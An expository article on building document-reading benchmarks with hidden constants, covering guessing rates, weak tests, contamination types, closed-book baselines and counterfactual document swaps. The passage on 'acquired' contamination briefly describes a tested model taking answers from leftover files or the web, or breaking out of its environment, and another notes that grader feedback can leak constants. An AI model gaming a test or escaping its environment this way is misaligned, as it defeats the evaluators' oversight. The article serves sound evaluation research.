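Avoiding round numbers gives only limited protection against guessing. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned language models avoid round numbers when they can choose freely, and that in the range up to 30, their most common choice was 17 in 14 of 33 test conditions. A model guessing a shop's returns limit would more likely say 14 or 30, based on what it has learned about shops. But if the wording of the task suggests an unusual value, 17 may be one of its first guesses.

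### Why three tries are not three independent guesses

*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points out that the pass@k formula treats each attempt as a separate draw from the model's possible answers. But all the draws come from the same model, with the same biases. Most models that *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025) asked for a random number from 1 to 10 used only two or three of the ten values. A model that favors so few values will often repeat a wrong guess.

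*UpSkill* (2026) gives a rough correction. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the successes of any two attempts, then $k$ attempts are worth about

$$k_{\text{eff}}\approx\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, three attempts are worth only 1.5. For a model that succeeds 1.8% of the time per try, 5.3% is therefore closer to a ceiling than to a prediction.

Real results also differ from the simple calculation. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 solved 69% of tasks with one attempt and 82% with three. If every attempt at every task had an independent 69% chance of success, three attempts would solve 97%. The actual figure is lower probably because the model solves some tasks nearly every time and others almost never. Guessing a constant probably follows the same pattern.

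Zhou and colleagues allow three trials per task but run the model at temperature 0, where it almost always chooses the most likely next piece of text. The model will probably produce the correct constant every time if that is its most likely guess, but may never produce it if it is the second most likely, even with a probability of 30%. An agent's steps can still differ between runs, but three such trials add little to a guessing model's chance of success.

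A model that could see its failed attempts would do better, because it could try a different guess. Kawamoto and colleagues define a case with $k$ different guesses, in which the chance of success is the sum of the probabilities of the $k$ best guesses. With ten equally likely limits, three different guesses succeed 30% of the time, compared with 27% for three independent ones.

### Tests that accept the wrong constant

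All of this assumes that a program with a wrong constant fails, but as the first returns task showed, it can pass if the test cases are widely spaced. With cases at 5 and 30 days, a program with a guessed limit of 15 days passes, as does one with the true limit of 17. Only a case at 16 or 17 days can distinguish them.

If the latest accepted return is on day $a$ and the earliest refused one is on day $b$, then $b-a$ whole-number limits pass. If the tests include an accepted return at 5 days and a refused one at 30, 25 limits pass, from 5 to 29, and a model can guess any of them, not only 17. If this raises its probability of guessing an acceptable limit from 0.1 to 0.95, its chance of passing the earlier three-constant task rises from 1.8% to 17.1% on one try, and to 43% over three independent tries. Weak tests can thus undo most of the benefit of choosing an unusual constant. Kawamoto and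 colleagues' theory also covers this situation, since it allows an attacker to succeed by naming any set of values that includes the secret.

Constants in formulas are usually easier to determine. The refund on an $80 item changes by 80 cents for each percentage point of the handling charge, so a single case distinguishes 13% from 12% or 14%. A 5-cent item would not distinguish them, because every whole-number charge from 1% to 20% gives a refund of 4 cents after rounding down.

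Errors in two constants can also cancel out. Club members have 25 days to return unopened goods, the basic 17 plus 8 extra. If all the cases about the time limit concern members with unopened goods, a program that uses 14 and 11 instead passes them all, even those at exactly 25 and 26 days. To catch this, the designer needs another pair of cases at 17 and 18 days for customers who are not members.

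Zhou and colleagues ask for test cases at boundaries, and under their judging prompt, a task scores low if more than 70% of its cases have the same output. But varied outputs don't guarantee that the cases test a constant's exact value. For example, the cases at 5 and 30 days produce one ACCEPT and one REFUSE. A more reliable check is to change each constant in the reference solution slightly and rerun the test cases. If changing 17 to 16 or 18 leaves all the outputs the same, no test detects the change. Software engineers use this method, called mutation testing, to find gaps in ordinary tests.

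Adding more test cases far from the boundary adds almost no evidence about the constant a program uses. A program that passes at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 days provides hardly more evidence about its time limit than one that passes at 5 days. *Beyond Pass@k* objects to counting test cases as if they were independent attempts, and counting these five passes as independent evidence would be a similar mistake.

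### Examples that reveal the constant

The cases that best distinguish the right constant from a wrong one also reveal the right constant if they appear in the tested model's input.

How much a worked example in the question reveals depends on its output. Suppose a model considers every limit from 1 to 64 days equally likely, so its chance of guessing correctly is 1 in 64. Three examples at 16, 32 and 48 days divide the possible limits into four groups, and their outputs show which group contains the true limit. This raises the chance of a correct guess to 4 in 64, which is still low. But two examples at 17 and 18 days reveal the limit completely if their outputs differ. Six examples would also reveal it if each fell in the middle of the range that the previous ones left open.

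Numerical outputs reveal much more. A reader can calculate the 13% charge from a single example in which an opened $80 item gets a refund of $69.60. Designers who want to show the format can use a case that depends on no hidden constant, such as a return that is far beyond any plausible limit and is refused, with a refund of zero.

Feedback from the grader similarly reveals information about the constants. An agent that can submit programs repeatedly and learns only whether each one passed can still rule out at least one set of constants with every failure. Hiding the test cases therefore protects the constants fully only if the agent gets no result before its final submission.

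### Five ways an answer can get into the model

Contamination takes several forms, and the boundary's name doesn't specify which ones it is meant to prevent. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) distinguishes five, based on where the contaminating information comes from and which precautions fail to stop it.

In *direct* contamination, the training data includes the benchmark items in some form. In *derivative* contamination, it includes the material the designers used to write the items, but not the items themselves. For the returns task, that material is the shop's policy.

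*Temporal* contamination involves an outcome that became known after the events the item describes. For example, an item might ask a model to forecast next year's fee under a regulation. A model trained after the authority announced the fee can recall it instead of making a forecast. In *distributional* contamination, the item is new, but the model has seen so many similar ones that it can follow the usual template without the intended reasoning. For example, a model that has seen hundreds of refund calculators may write a typical one and get much of it right.

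The remaining type, *acquired* contamination, happens during the test. The model finds the answer in a file the designers left in its working environment, retrieves it from the web, or breaks out of the environment to get it. Whether this happens therefore depends on the particular run, and careful handling of the training data cannot prevent it.

Angulo and colleagues call contamination direct if keeping the benchmark private would have prevented the exposure, and derivative if it would not. Contamination of a benchmark built from public documents is usually derivative. Their example is a private set of clinical genetics questions written from published case reports. Because the reports are on the web, the benchmark is "contaminated upon creation" even though the questions are private. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) describes a related problem in tests of search agents, where a model's broad knowledge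 can cover the facts that the questions ask for. Checks that look for copies of the questions in the training data cannot detect this.

Angulo and colleagues recommend tracking where source material comes from and writing items whose answer is in no single source. Using constants from three sections of one policy only partly follows this advice, because a model may have memorized all three. Such a model would still have to combine the rules in a working program, so the item remains a fair test of applying rules, but it no longer tests whether the model took them from the document it was given.

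Designers could try to find out whether a model has already seen their material. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, calculated the limits of such audits for benchmark items, and the reasoning carries over to source documents. If exposure leaves no trace in the behaviour an auditor can observe, no test will detect it. If it does leave a trace, the smallest share of exposed items that an audit can detect 80% of the time, with a 5% rate of false alarms, is approximately

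$$\alpha_{\min}\approx\frac{2.486}{e\sqrt{m}}$$

where $m$ is the number of independent items and $e$ is the difference between the detector's average scores on seen and unseen items, in standard deviations. With 100 items and a difference of 0.5, about half the benchmark would have to be exposed. The formula is only a rough guide, since Shihab and colleagues found it unreliable for small audits. They also warn against counting closely related items as independent, so 100 tasks from ten documents may provide little more evidence than ten tasks. An audit that finds nothing may simply have been too weak.

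The taxonomy has no obvious place for a constant that the designers put in the question. The model receives it during the test, as in acquired contamination, but does nothing to obtain it. The boundary blocks this route more reliably than any other. The table lists the main leakage routes, including those that match one of the five types.

| Leakage route | Type of contamination | Does the boundary block it? |
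|---|---|---|
| The question text contains the constant | None of the five | Yes |
| A field in the test inputs contains the constant | None of the five | Yes |
| Worked examples allow the model to calculate it | None of the five | Only if reviewers check what the examples reveal |
| The training data included the question without its solution | Direct | Yes, because the question does not contain the constant |
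| The training data included the reference solution or the test cases | Direct | No |
| The training data included the source document or a copy of its rules | Derivative | No |
| The training data included an outcome announced later | Temporal | No |
| The constant is a common default or legal convention | Distributional is the closest | No |
| The model finds the solution in a file or on the web during the test | Acquired | No |

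## Tests with the document taken away

In a closed-book check, researchers run a model on the same task with and without the source document, changing nothing else. If the model succeeds without the document, it did not need the document for that task. The check can catch a constant that the model remembers, guesses or infers from a hint that the reviewers missed.

Zhou and colleagues don't let the model decline to answer in either of their checks, so a model that has never seen the returns policy has to pick a time limit. Other designers let the model abstain, which lowers closed-book scores because the model guesses less often. Forcing a guess seems better for hidden constants, since a tested model that can't find the constant in the document will probably guess too.

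A closed-book success is stronger evidence than a failure. If a model writes 17 days, 13% and 8 days without seeing the policy, the task doesn't test whether that model can read. If it fails, another model might still succeed, or the same model might on its next attempt.

### Question-only baselines

The method comes from research on reading tests. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) noted that many of the hundreds of papers competing on these tests never reported how well a model could do while ignoring the passage or the question. They made two damaged versions of each of five popular datasets. In the question-only version, they replaced the passage with random words and, if the model needed candidate answers to choose from, scattered those among the words. In the passage-only version, they attached a random question to each passage. They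 then apparently trained existing types of model on the damaged data and compared the results with those on the intact data.

| Dataset | Intact | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test, missing verbs | 52.5% | 55.7% | 36.0% |
| Children's Book Test, missing names | 74.9% | 50.6% | 40.8% |
| Who-did-What, missing names | 67.0% | 41.8% | 52.2% |
| CNN, missing names replaced by markers | 77.8% | 25.6% | 38.3% |
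| SQuAD, answers copied from the passage | 70.7% | 0.6% | 10.9% |

The rows come from three kinds of model, so figures are comparable only within a row. In the Children's Book Test, a model reads 20 sentences of a story and fills in a missing word in the next one. For verbs, the models did slightly better without the story, presumably because the rest of the sentence is enough to guess the verb. In Who-did-What, the missing word is a person's name in a news report. Kaushik and Lipton suspected that the models had memorized facts about particular people, and they took this as support for the neutral markers that Hermann and colleagues had used in the CNN data.

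The SQuAD result looks excellent partly because of the format. A model had to copy its answer from the passage, and in the question-only version the passage was mostly random words. A current model writes its own answers, and SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, so it could probably answer many of the questions from memory.

Today's closed-book checks also differ in using a ready-made model that hasn't been trained on the benchmark's own items. Such a model has far more world knowledge than the models of 2018 did, but it has had no chance to learn the question writer's habits. Suppose a writing model uses the number 17 in many of its tasks. A model trained on a few hundred of those tasks would learn to guess 17, while a ready-made one might not. Designers who release a large training set alongside their test would need to run the check with both kinds of model.

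The passage-only version is less useful for programming tasks, because the question specifies what function to write. But designers can remove only part of the document. *Analyzing Multiple-Choice Reading and Listening Comprehension Tests* (2023) distinguishes "zero comprehension", where world knowledge is enough to answer, from "partial comprehension", where a small part of the text is enough. In the Children's Book Test, some models did about as well with only the last sentence of the story as with all 20 sentences.

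*XL-DocBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about professional documents up to 2,303 pages long, turns this into a filter. Its pipeline selects several chapters or sections, has a model write a question that needs all of them, and then removes them one at a time. If $\mathcal{U}$ is the set of selected sections, a question $q$ stays only if

$$\text{for every } u \in \mathcal{U},\quad q \text{ is not answerable from } \mathcal{U}\setminus\{u\}$$

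according to a model acting as judge. For the returns task, the judge would have to find the task unanswerable without Section 2, without Section 5 and without Section 7. The filter is rough. When human experts later marked the pages that each question really needed, 27% of the final questions needed only one.

### How often models succeed without the text

The highest recent figures come from multiple-choice tests. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) wanted to make such tests harder by combining the answer options of several questions into one list. To remove questions that did not need the text, they first gave 3,972 questions from QuALITY, a set about long articles, to Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemma 4 26B without the articles. They dropped every question that at least two models answered correctly.

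Some of these successes must be luck. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses blindly is right 25% of the time, and the chance that at least two of three independent guesses are right is

$$3\times 0.25^2\times 0.75+0.25^3=0.141+0.016\approx 0.156$$

or 15.6%. The screen removed 49.7%. All three models were right on 28.8% of the questions, compared with 1.6% for blind guessing. As a rough estimate, suppose that at least two of the models can really answer a share $s$ of the questions and that all three guess blindly on the rest. Then $s+(1-s)\times 0.156=0.497$, which makes $s$ about 40%. The other 10% or so of the questions were probably fine, and the filter lost them to luck.

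The same screen marked 64.4% of RACE, a collection of reading questions from English exams. Removing the marked questions would have left too few per passage for the new format, so Eltahir and colleagues kept them.

These rates don't apply to hidden constants, because multiple-choice options contain clues of their own. Eltahir and colleagues cite an earlier finding that models shown only the options beat a simple baseline in 11 of 12 cases. A model that has to write a program with the right time limit isn't given four limits to choose from.

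A test on invented documents gave a much lower rate. Moharir, Arya and Kembhavi (2026), in *RECON*, used software to construct 24 criminal, medical and financial cases, had language models write them up as case files of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens (pieces of words), and produced 1,604 questions about them. GPT-5.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted every question without the file and could abstain. At least two of the three were right on 190 questions (11.8%), which Moharir and colleagues excluded from the main evaluation.

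They call this a contamination filter, but the models could not have remembered case files written after their training. The models' answers must have come from guesses or from clues in the questions. Blind guessing alone doesn't seem to explain the result. Even if every question had been a single choice among six options and no model had abstained, independent guesses would have flagged only 7.4%. Only 392 of the questions have that format, and most of the others are harder to guess. Either the wording contained clues, or the three models tended to make the same guesses. So inventing the document prevents models from remembering it, but they can still answer some questions without it.

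*XL-DocBench* is harder to interpret because there is no published count of the questions rejected by its no-context filter. In this filter, a judge sees only the question and rejects it if general knowledge, information about the document, or careless wording gives away the answer. The pipeline generated 3,550 candidate questions, of which 2,104 passed a check by human experts and 1,519 stayed in the final set. The filter was the largest single cause of rejection, but there were others, so the 2,031 candidates left out don't measure how many questions were answerable without the documents.

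This kind of filter can't catch another shortcut in the final set. For 218 questions (14.4%), the right response is that the documents do not contain the answer, so a program that always gave this response would score 14.4% without opening a file. GPT-5.2, reading the documents as page images, was right on 88.3% of these questions but only 22.9% of the whole set, so roughly half of its score came from declining to answer. A closed-book baseline should therefore include the best fixed answer as well as a model's best guesses.

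### Judging a question is different from answering it

Some designers ask a model whether a question needs its source instead of grading the model's answer to it. *OenoBench* (Khudov, 2026) gives reason for caution about this method. Khudov collected 38,104 facts about wine from government registries, journals, Wikipedia and other sources, and had models turn them into multiple-choice questions. A panel of Claude, GPT and Gemini models then judged, without seeing the source fact, whether general knowledge was enough to answer each question.

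In a sample of 50 questions, the panel judged about 83% solvable without the source, while human judgment put the share at about 12%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.007. Khudov concluded that models overstate how much is general knowledge, because they have absorbed so much about wine in training. He therefore labelled the 1,601 questions the panel had flagged across the whole benchmark, but did not remove them.

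The two percentages probably measure different things. With four options, guessing would get about 25% right, so 12% is too low to be an ordinary test score. The reviewers also rated whether each question needed its source, and the human figure may well come from those ratings. Models may also know more about wine than the reviewers. If so, the panel's estimate could be right for models even though it is far too high for people, and a designer filtering a benchmark for models needs the figure for models.

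The full results partly support the panel's flags. All 16 model configurations Khudov tested did better on the flagged questions, by an average of 32.6 percentage points. Some of that gap is circular, because several tested models belong to the same families as the panel models. But the gap was at least 26.6 points for every configuration, including those from developers with no model on the panel.

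The panel also missed many solvable questions. Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's o3 scored about 70% on the unflagged questions, apparently given only the question and its options. So the panel flagged more questions as solvable than humans could answer, but fewer than the best models could. Grading actual answers avoids the overcounting, but a later model may still be able to answer questions that the models used for screening could not.

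### What filtering does to the scores

Once designers have used a model to filter a benchmark, that model's closed-book score on the remaining questions is no longer a fair measure of what it knows. This happens even if the model knows nothing. Suppose three models guess blindly on four-option questions, and the designers drop every question that at least two of them get right. A question that the first model answered correctly stays only if the other two were wrong, so its score on the remaining questions is

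$$\frac{0.25\times0.75^2}{1-0.156}\approx 0.167$$

or 16.7%, well below the 25% it would get by guessing again. A fourth model that also guesses blindly still gets 25%. The filter has removed nothing but luck, yet the remaining questions look as if they were unusually hard to guess.

Moharir and colleagues report a closed-book accuracy of 5.7% after filtering and describe such figures as "a downward-biased floor by construction". GPT-5.1 scored 4.1% without the case files and 20.3% with them, and part of that 16-point gain comes from the filter.

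Qwen3-8B gives a fairer estimate because it had no part in filtering QuALITY. Without the articles, it scored 0.33 on the remaining questions, compared with 0.25 for guessing. If it could answer some questions and guessed blindly on the rest, it could answer about 11%. It might equally have been unable to answer any outright but able to rule out one implausible option per question, since guessing among three options also gives 0.33. Either way, the filter greatly reduced the problem but did not remove it. Eltahir and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning where they could, and models that reason first might do better without the articles.

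A filter can also become less effective as newer models answer more questions without the document. On a part of RACE, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 0.561 without the passages and the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 0.674. This is only one pair of models, but the increase is what one would expect, and a screen by GPT-5 is probably out of date for the models of late 2026. Repeating the check takes little work or compute, since it needs no new questions and no long documents in the prompt.

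Some tasks also pass by chance. If designers accept a task when five closed-book attempts in a row fail, a task that the model solves on 20% of its attempts has a 33% chance of being accepted. Zhou and colleagues send a task that misses their limits back for rewriting and then check it again. If the rewriting changed nothing important, a task like this would have about a 70% chance of passing at least one of three five-attempt checks. Designers could avoid this by running fresh attempts on the accepted tasks and reporting that result.

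Filters that use open-book results also affect the scores, but not always in the same direction. The table shows an invented set of 100 tasks. A model solves 20 of them with or without the document, solves 40 only with it, and fails the other 40 either way. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example uses the same model for filtering and testing and assumes its answers don't change between runs.

| Tasks the designers remove | Tasks left | Closed-book | Open-book | Document gain |
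|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 20% | 60% | 40 points |
| Solved without the document | 80 | 0% | 50% | 50 points |
| Solved with the document | 40 | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| Failed with the document | 60 | 33% | 100% | 67 points |
| Solved without the document, or failed with it | 40 | 0% | 100% | 100 points |

The same model and the same tasks can produce any document gain from 0 to 100 points. The filters for RECON and QuALITY resemble the second row. The filter Liu and colleagues used for GACC-Bench is close to the last row. Zhou and colleagues discard tasks that are too easy in either check, which is a milder combination of the second and third rows.

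So when a benchmark leaves out easy tasks, a low open-book score is partly the result of that choice. The last step in building *XL-DocBench* removed 585 expert-confirmed questions because they were too easy. The best system, GPT-5.4 with a search tool called SimpleDoc, got 44.0% of the remaining 1,519. If it had answered all 585 correctly, its score on the full expert-confirmed set would have been about 60%. Leaving out easy questions is reasonable when the aim is to rank strong systems, but the resulting score is weak evidence of how often such systems misread documents in ordinary use.

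### The scores in SkillGenBench

SkillGenBench has the clearest boundary of the benchmarks, so its results should be good evidence about whether the boundary works. Zhou and colleagues had one model, MiniMax-2.5, attempt the tasks with skills from several skill-writing systems and, as a baseline, without any skill. Without a skill, it solved 23.4% of the document tasks in at least one of three attempts. The published percentages fit a total of 64 document tasks, so 23.4% is 15 tasks.

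The meaning of the 23.4% score depends on whether the model had the documents. If it didn't, either it recalled or guessed the constants in almost a quarter of the tasks or the tests accepted wrong constants, and the boundary has largely failed. If it did, the figure is an ordinary open-book score, not evidence of leakage.

The documents were probably available in the runs without skills, although Zhou and colleagues do not say so directly. Their instructions to the agent list a folder of documentation in its workspace, but those instructions also require the use of a skill, so the baseline must have had a different version of them. Zhou and colleagues also describe each task as a package that includes its source materials, and they mention that runs without skills took place in "the same visible task environment". However, they suggest that a bad skill can interfere with the model's parametric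 knowledge, which would be an odd emphasis if the model also had the document.

The scores make it more likely that the baseline was open-book. When the agent was given skills, it also had the documentation folder, and it averaged 22.9% across five ways of writing the skills. If the baseline had been closed-book, adding both the document and a skill made from it would have brought no improvement, which is hard to believe of tasks that had passed a check for closed-book success. The similar scores are much less surprising if both runs were open-book, because a skill written from a document the agent already has may add little.

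On that reading, the 23.4% doesn't estimate how often the boundary fails. It isn't a clean measure of reading ability either, because the designers had already removed tasks that a strong model often solved with the document. The sample is also small, with 15 successes in 64 tasks, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 35%. That range includes the scores of every combination of skill-writing system and model except one, which scored 14.1%. The highest score, 31.2%, is only five tasks above the baseline.

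An easy and informative experiment would be to empty the documentation folder, block web access, and have MiniMax-2.5 attempt the same 64 tasks again without a skill. A score near zero would mean that the model can't recall or guess the constants, while a score near 23% would mean that the documents contributed almost nothing. MiniMax-2.5 took no part in the filtering as described, so its closed-book score would not have the downward bias that GPT-5's would. Stronger models would need the same test because they may have memorized more.

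### When the document makes the difference

A model that fails the returns task without the policy and passes with it may still not have taken the 17 days from Section 2. The question refers only to "the shop's policy", but the document has the shop's name at the top. A model that learned this shop's rules in training could recall the limit from the name. The closed-book check would not detect this, because it removes the name along with the rest of the document.

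Designers can reduce this problem by including the shop's name and the policy's title in the closed-book prompt, so that the model has those cues in both runs. If it still fails the closed-book run, its open-book success is more likely to have come from reading the document. But other parts of a long document, such as its headings or an unusual phrase, could also trigger a memory, and adding all of them would amount to supplying the document.

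A model may also need the document for some constants but not others. It might remember the 17 days, guess the 8 extra days and read only the 13% charge. It would then fail without the policy and pass with it, as would a model that had read all three sections. Removing one section at a time would reveal some of this, since the model would still pass without Section 2. But a closed-book success does not prove that the model doesn't use the document when it has one. It may remember the 17 days and still use Section 2. As long as the remembered and printed limits match, its answer will be the same whichever one it uses.

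## Tests with a changed, new or invented document

Changing the time limit in the shop's policy shows whether a model read the limit or remembered it. Once Section 2 allows 23 days, a program that uses the remembered limit gives wrong answers. A source document with deliberately altered facts is called a counterfactual document. It makes a stronger test than hiding the constant, because the shop's name, the headings and the wording stay in the prompt, and any memory of the old limit they trigger now leads to an error that the tests can catch.

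### Swapping one constant

In a constant swap, the designers change the limit from 17 to 23 in both the policy and the reference solution but leave the question text the same. They then run the edited solution to get new expected outputs, give the model the edited policy, and group the submitted programs by the limit they use.

The test inputs usually have to change as well. Cases at 17 and 18 days were enough to identify the old limit, but under the new policy both outputs are ACCEPT, so a program with a guessed limit of 30 days would pass. Four cases identify both limits:

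| Days between delivery and return | Expected output (23 days) | Program with the old 17 days | Program with a guessed 14 days | Program with a guessed 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | ACCEPT | ACCEPT | REFUSE | ACCEPT |
| 18 | ACCEPT | REFUSE | REFUSE | ACCEPT |
| 23 | ACCEPT | REFUSE | REFUSE | ACCEPT |
| 24 | REFUSE | REFUSE | REFUSE | ACCEPT |

A program that accepts at 17 days and refuses at 18 must be using a 17-day limit, and one that accepts at 23 and refuses at 24 must be using a 23-day limit. The outputs therefore show whether a program uses the new value, the old value or some other value, without anyone having to read the code.

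Suppose a model makes 40 attempts with each version of the policy. With the original, 34 programs are correct (85%). With the edited policy, 24 programs use the new limit of 23 days, 12 use the old limit of 17 and 4 use another limit. The pass rate drops to 60%, mostly because of the 12 programs that use the old limit. With the original policy, those 12 would have looked like successful reading. From the pass rate alone, the designers couldn't have ruled out that the edit had made the policy harder to follow.

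The new value should be plausible but hard to guess, so 30 would be a poor choice. A closed-book run can confirm that the model rarely produces 23 on its own.

*Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026), which tests a way of storing a passage in a small add-on to a model's weights, uses two versions of this idea. In the first, the researchers make two copies of a passage that differ in a single fact, with an invented value in each, and ask the same question about both. If the answer changes with the copy, the copy must have caused the change. The second is effectively a constant swap, though the paper doesn't call it that. The researchers edit a passage to contradict something the model already answers correctly without the passage, then count how many answers match the edited value and how many match the original.

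Swapping the constants one at a time shows which ones the model reads from the document. If it reads only the 13% charge, its output will change only when the charge does. A swap can also expose a leak in the question text. If a worked example in the question still implies 17 days, some programs will follow the example instead of the policy, and the old value will appear even with models that have no memory of the shop.

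### Keeping the altered text consistent

A real policy rarely mentions its time limit only once. It might add that a parcel delivered on March 1 can be returned until March 18, or that club members have 25 days in all. After the swap, these should become March 24 and 31 days. If the designers miss one of them, the document contradicts itself, and a program that uses the old limit may be a reasonable reading of it.

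In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) made ten fictitious versions of each of 100 Wikipedia article introductions on famous topics, such as the Apollo program. They wrote 12 questions about each introduction, then marked its names, numbers and dates and wrote rules that any replacements had to obey. If a text reports fourteen casualties, nine injured and five dead, the new numbers must still add up. Events must stay in order, and new numbers must stay near the old ones to avoid impossible values, such as a lifespan of 800 years. A solver picked numbers that satisfied all the rules.

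Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the markings, rules and questions, but people had to correct almost half of the question-and-answer pairs. The whole process took about two hours per document, and a regulation with dozens of linked deadlines would presumably take longer.

All nine models did worse on the fictitious texts. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the text, accuracy fell by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the nine, fell from 95.7% to 92.3% across all questions, a 78% increase in errors. Only 1.0% to 3.2% of the failed reasoning answers matched the original text. Tighidet and colleagues conclude that familiar material helps models reason, but that models seldom recite a stored answer instead of reasoning.

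These results don't show that a constant swap would also turn up few old values. The texts had new names throughout, so they contained little to cue a model to produce the Apollo program's dates. A constant swap keeps the shop's name, which remains as a cue. Many of the questions also needed a calculation, and a model is less likely to have memorized that result than a number printed in a policy.

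Another of their experiments is closer to a swap, because they replaced only some of the names and numbers and left familiar facts beside altered ones. Accuracy fell as the share of replacements rose towards half, then partly recovered as the text became fully fictitious. A half-changed document can be harder than an invented one, probably because the remaining familiar facts lead the model to recall others that are no longer true. Unfortunately, they counted old answers only for the fully fictitious texts.

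### Rewriting the evidence in an existing test

Designers who already have a benchmark may prefer to repair it. In *LastingBench*, Fang, Sun and colleagues (2025) rewrote parts of four sets of questions about long texts. In their pipeline, a strong reasoning model answers a paraphrase of each question step by step, and software uses that reasoning as a search query to find the passages that support the answer. If the model cannot then answer from those passages alone, the search starts again. Next, a model writes several versions of the passages, changed to support a different answer, and the pipeline puts one version back into the full text.

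To choose among the versions, Fang and colleagues use perplexity (PPL), a measure of how surprising a model finds a text. For a question $q$ and a rewritten passage $C$, they calculate

$$\text{PPL}(q)-\text{PPL}(q\mid C)$$

and keep the passage with the highest result, which they interpret as the strongest contradiction of what the model knows. This interpretation is doubtful. A high result means that the passage makes the question less surprising, which shows that the two are related but not that the passage contradicts anything.

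The rewriting lowered most scores. On HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, GPT-4o fell from 69% to 45% and DeepSeek-V3 from 72% to 42%. Fang and colleagues also tried rewriting the evidence around a randomly chosen new answer. The ten models in that comparison averaged 60.3% accuracy on the original HotpotQA questions, 45.4% after random rewriting and 40.5% after Fang and colleagues' own method. Changing the answer at random therefore produced about three-quarters of the drop, and carefully choosing a contradiction added the rest.

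The main results give only the share of correct answers, not the share of old answers, so it is unclear how much of the drop was due to recall. On MuSiQue, another of the four sets, some of the smaller models improved; Qwen2.5-7B rose from 23% to 33%. Removing the benefit of memory can't raise a score, so the rewriting must also have made some questions easier, perhaps because the new passages state their answers more plainly.

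Fang and colleagues did count old answers in a separate test, in which they left the text alone and changed the question so that its original answer was wrong. Claude 3 Haiku still gave the original answer to 40% of the altered HotpotQA questions, GPT-4o to 18% and DeepSeek-V3 to 13%. The researchers attribute this to memory, but the text still contained the original answer, so a model could have taken it from there by mistake. A constant swap rules out this explanation because it removes the old value from the document.

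A model may fail some of these tests because it read the document correctly but decided that it was wrong. Fang and colleagues illustrate their method with a passage rewritten to replace Dubai with Mars, and a model that still answers Dubai may have done this. In ordinary use that can be good judgment, since documents can contain typing errors and a user might want to know that a regulation on file differs from the real one. Changing a limit from 17 days to 23 causes this problem much less, because a 23-day limit is plausible. Designers can also tell the model to follow the supplied document even where it seems mistaken, and ask it to quote the limit before writing the program. If it quotes 23 and then writes 17, it found the number but did not use it.

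### Replacing the names but keeping the reasoning

*Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents SeedRG, a pipeline that generates tests for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection of documents and gives the model what it finds. If the model already knows the answers, a bad search tool looks as good as a good one. SeedRG draws a graph of the people, places and things in a question and its passage, and the relations between them. A model then replaces each entry with an unfamiliar one of the same type, such as one band with another. SeedRG discards the result if the graph has changed shape or if a model answers correctly in any of three closed-book attempts.

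For comparison, a model also wrote new questions and passages directly from an example, with instructions to use different facts and make the passage necessary. It often failed to do this. One question asked for the nationality of the director of *Pan's Labyrinth*, which the tested model already knew. The table shows the results for GPT-5.

| Starting dataset | Original, closed-book | Direct generation, closed-book | SeedRG, closed-book | Original, with the right passage | SeedRG, with the right passage |
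|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 50.0% | 19.0% | 1.4% | 83.8% | 43.2% |
| WikiHop | 62.9% | 39.0% | 11.4% | 82.9% | 57.1% |
| QASC | 75.0% | 32.0% | 14.0% | 93.0% | 85.0% |

When a model was told to write questions that nobody can answer from memory, 19% to 39% of them were still answerable that way, compared with 1% to 14% for SeedRG. Across all three models in the study, the ranges were 18% to 53% and 1% to 17%. Each set contains only 70 to 100 questions. The QASC questions are multiple-choice, so some of the remaining correct answers on that set are probably guesses.

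The last two columns are less reassuring because GPT-5, even with the right passage, answered only 43.2% of the rewritten HotpotQA questions correctly, about half its original score. Liu, Zhang and colleagues report that SeedRG preserves difficulty, by which they mean that the graphs have nearly the same shape, but the scores suggest that difficulty also depends on other things. Part of the drop must be because memory no longer helped as much. Rewriting may also have removed information needed to answer some questions, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 73.0% of the same questions correctly, so missing information probably explains less than half of GPT-5's failures.

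They also count it as a defect when a generated text contradicts the answer the tested model gives without it. For example, direct generation produced a passage about a band called the Echoes with a lead guitarist named Alex Chen. Without the passage, the model named Vic Briggs, the guitarist of a real band of that name. By their count, 53% to 70% of the directly generated questions had this problem. But LastingBench creates such conflicts on purpose, as does a constant swap. Whether a conflict is a flaw depends on what the designers want to measure. It adds noise to a comparison of search tools, but it is the most informative case for finding out whether a model answers from memory or from the document.

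### A check for the benefit of the document

Rewriting a document can also come before checking whether it helps. The AllSpark Team (2026) did this in *Learning to Learn from Context* to produce training material, but the method would also work for a benchmark. The team collected 3,515 public documents, including internet standards, court opinions and game rules. A model renamed people and things, altered numbers, renumbered sections and shuffled lists. It then wrote questions, each with a rubric of at least seven requirements for a good answer, at least five of which had to cite specific values from the document.

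Another model answered each question once with the rewritten document and once from memory. If $p_+$ is the share of requirements it met with the document and $p_-$ the share it met without, the team kept a question only if

$$p_+\ge 0.60,\qquad p_-\le 0.30,\qquad p_+-p_-\ge 0.40$$

A question with shares of 60% and 25% passes the first two conditions but fails the third. Unlike the limits in SkillGenBench, these conditions include a minimum for the open-book answer, which removes questions that the document doesn't answer. They allow a closed-book score above zero because an answer can meet some requirements, such as those about format, without the document.

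At first, 32.5% of the questions failed even with altered numbers, which is a good reason not to treat altered numbers as sufficient protection on their own. The team had the model write a replacement for each failed question and included the reason for the rejection in the prompt. If the replacement also failed, they discarded the question.

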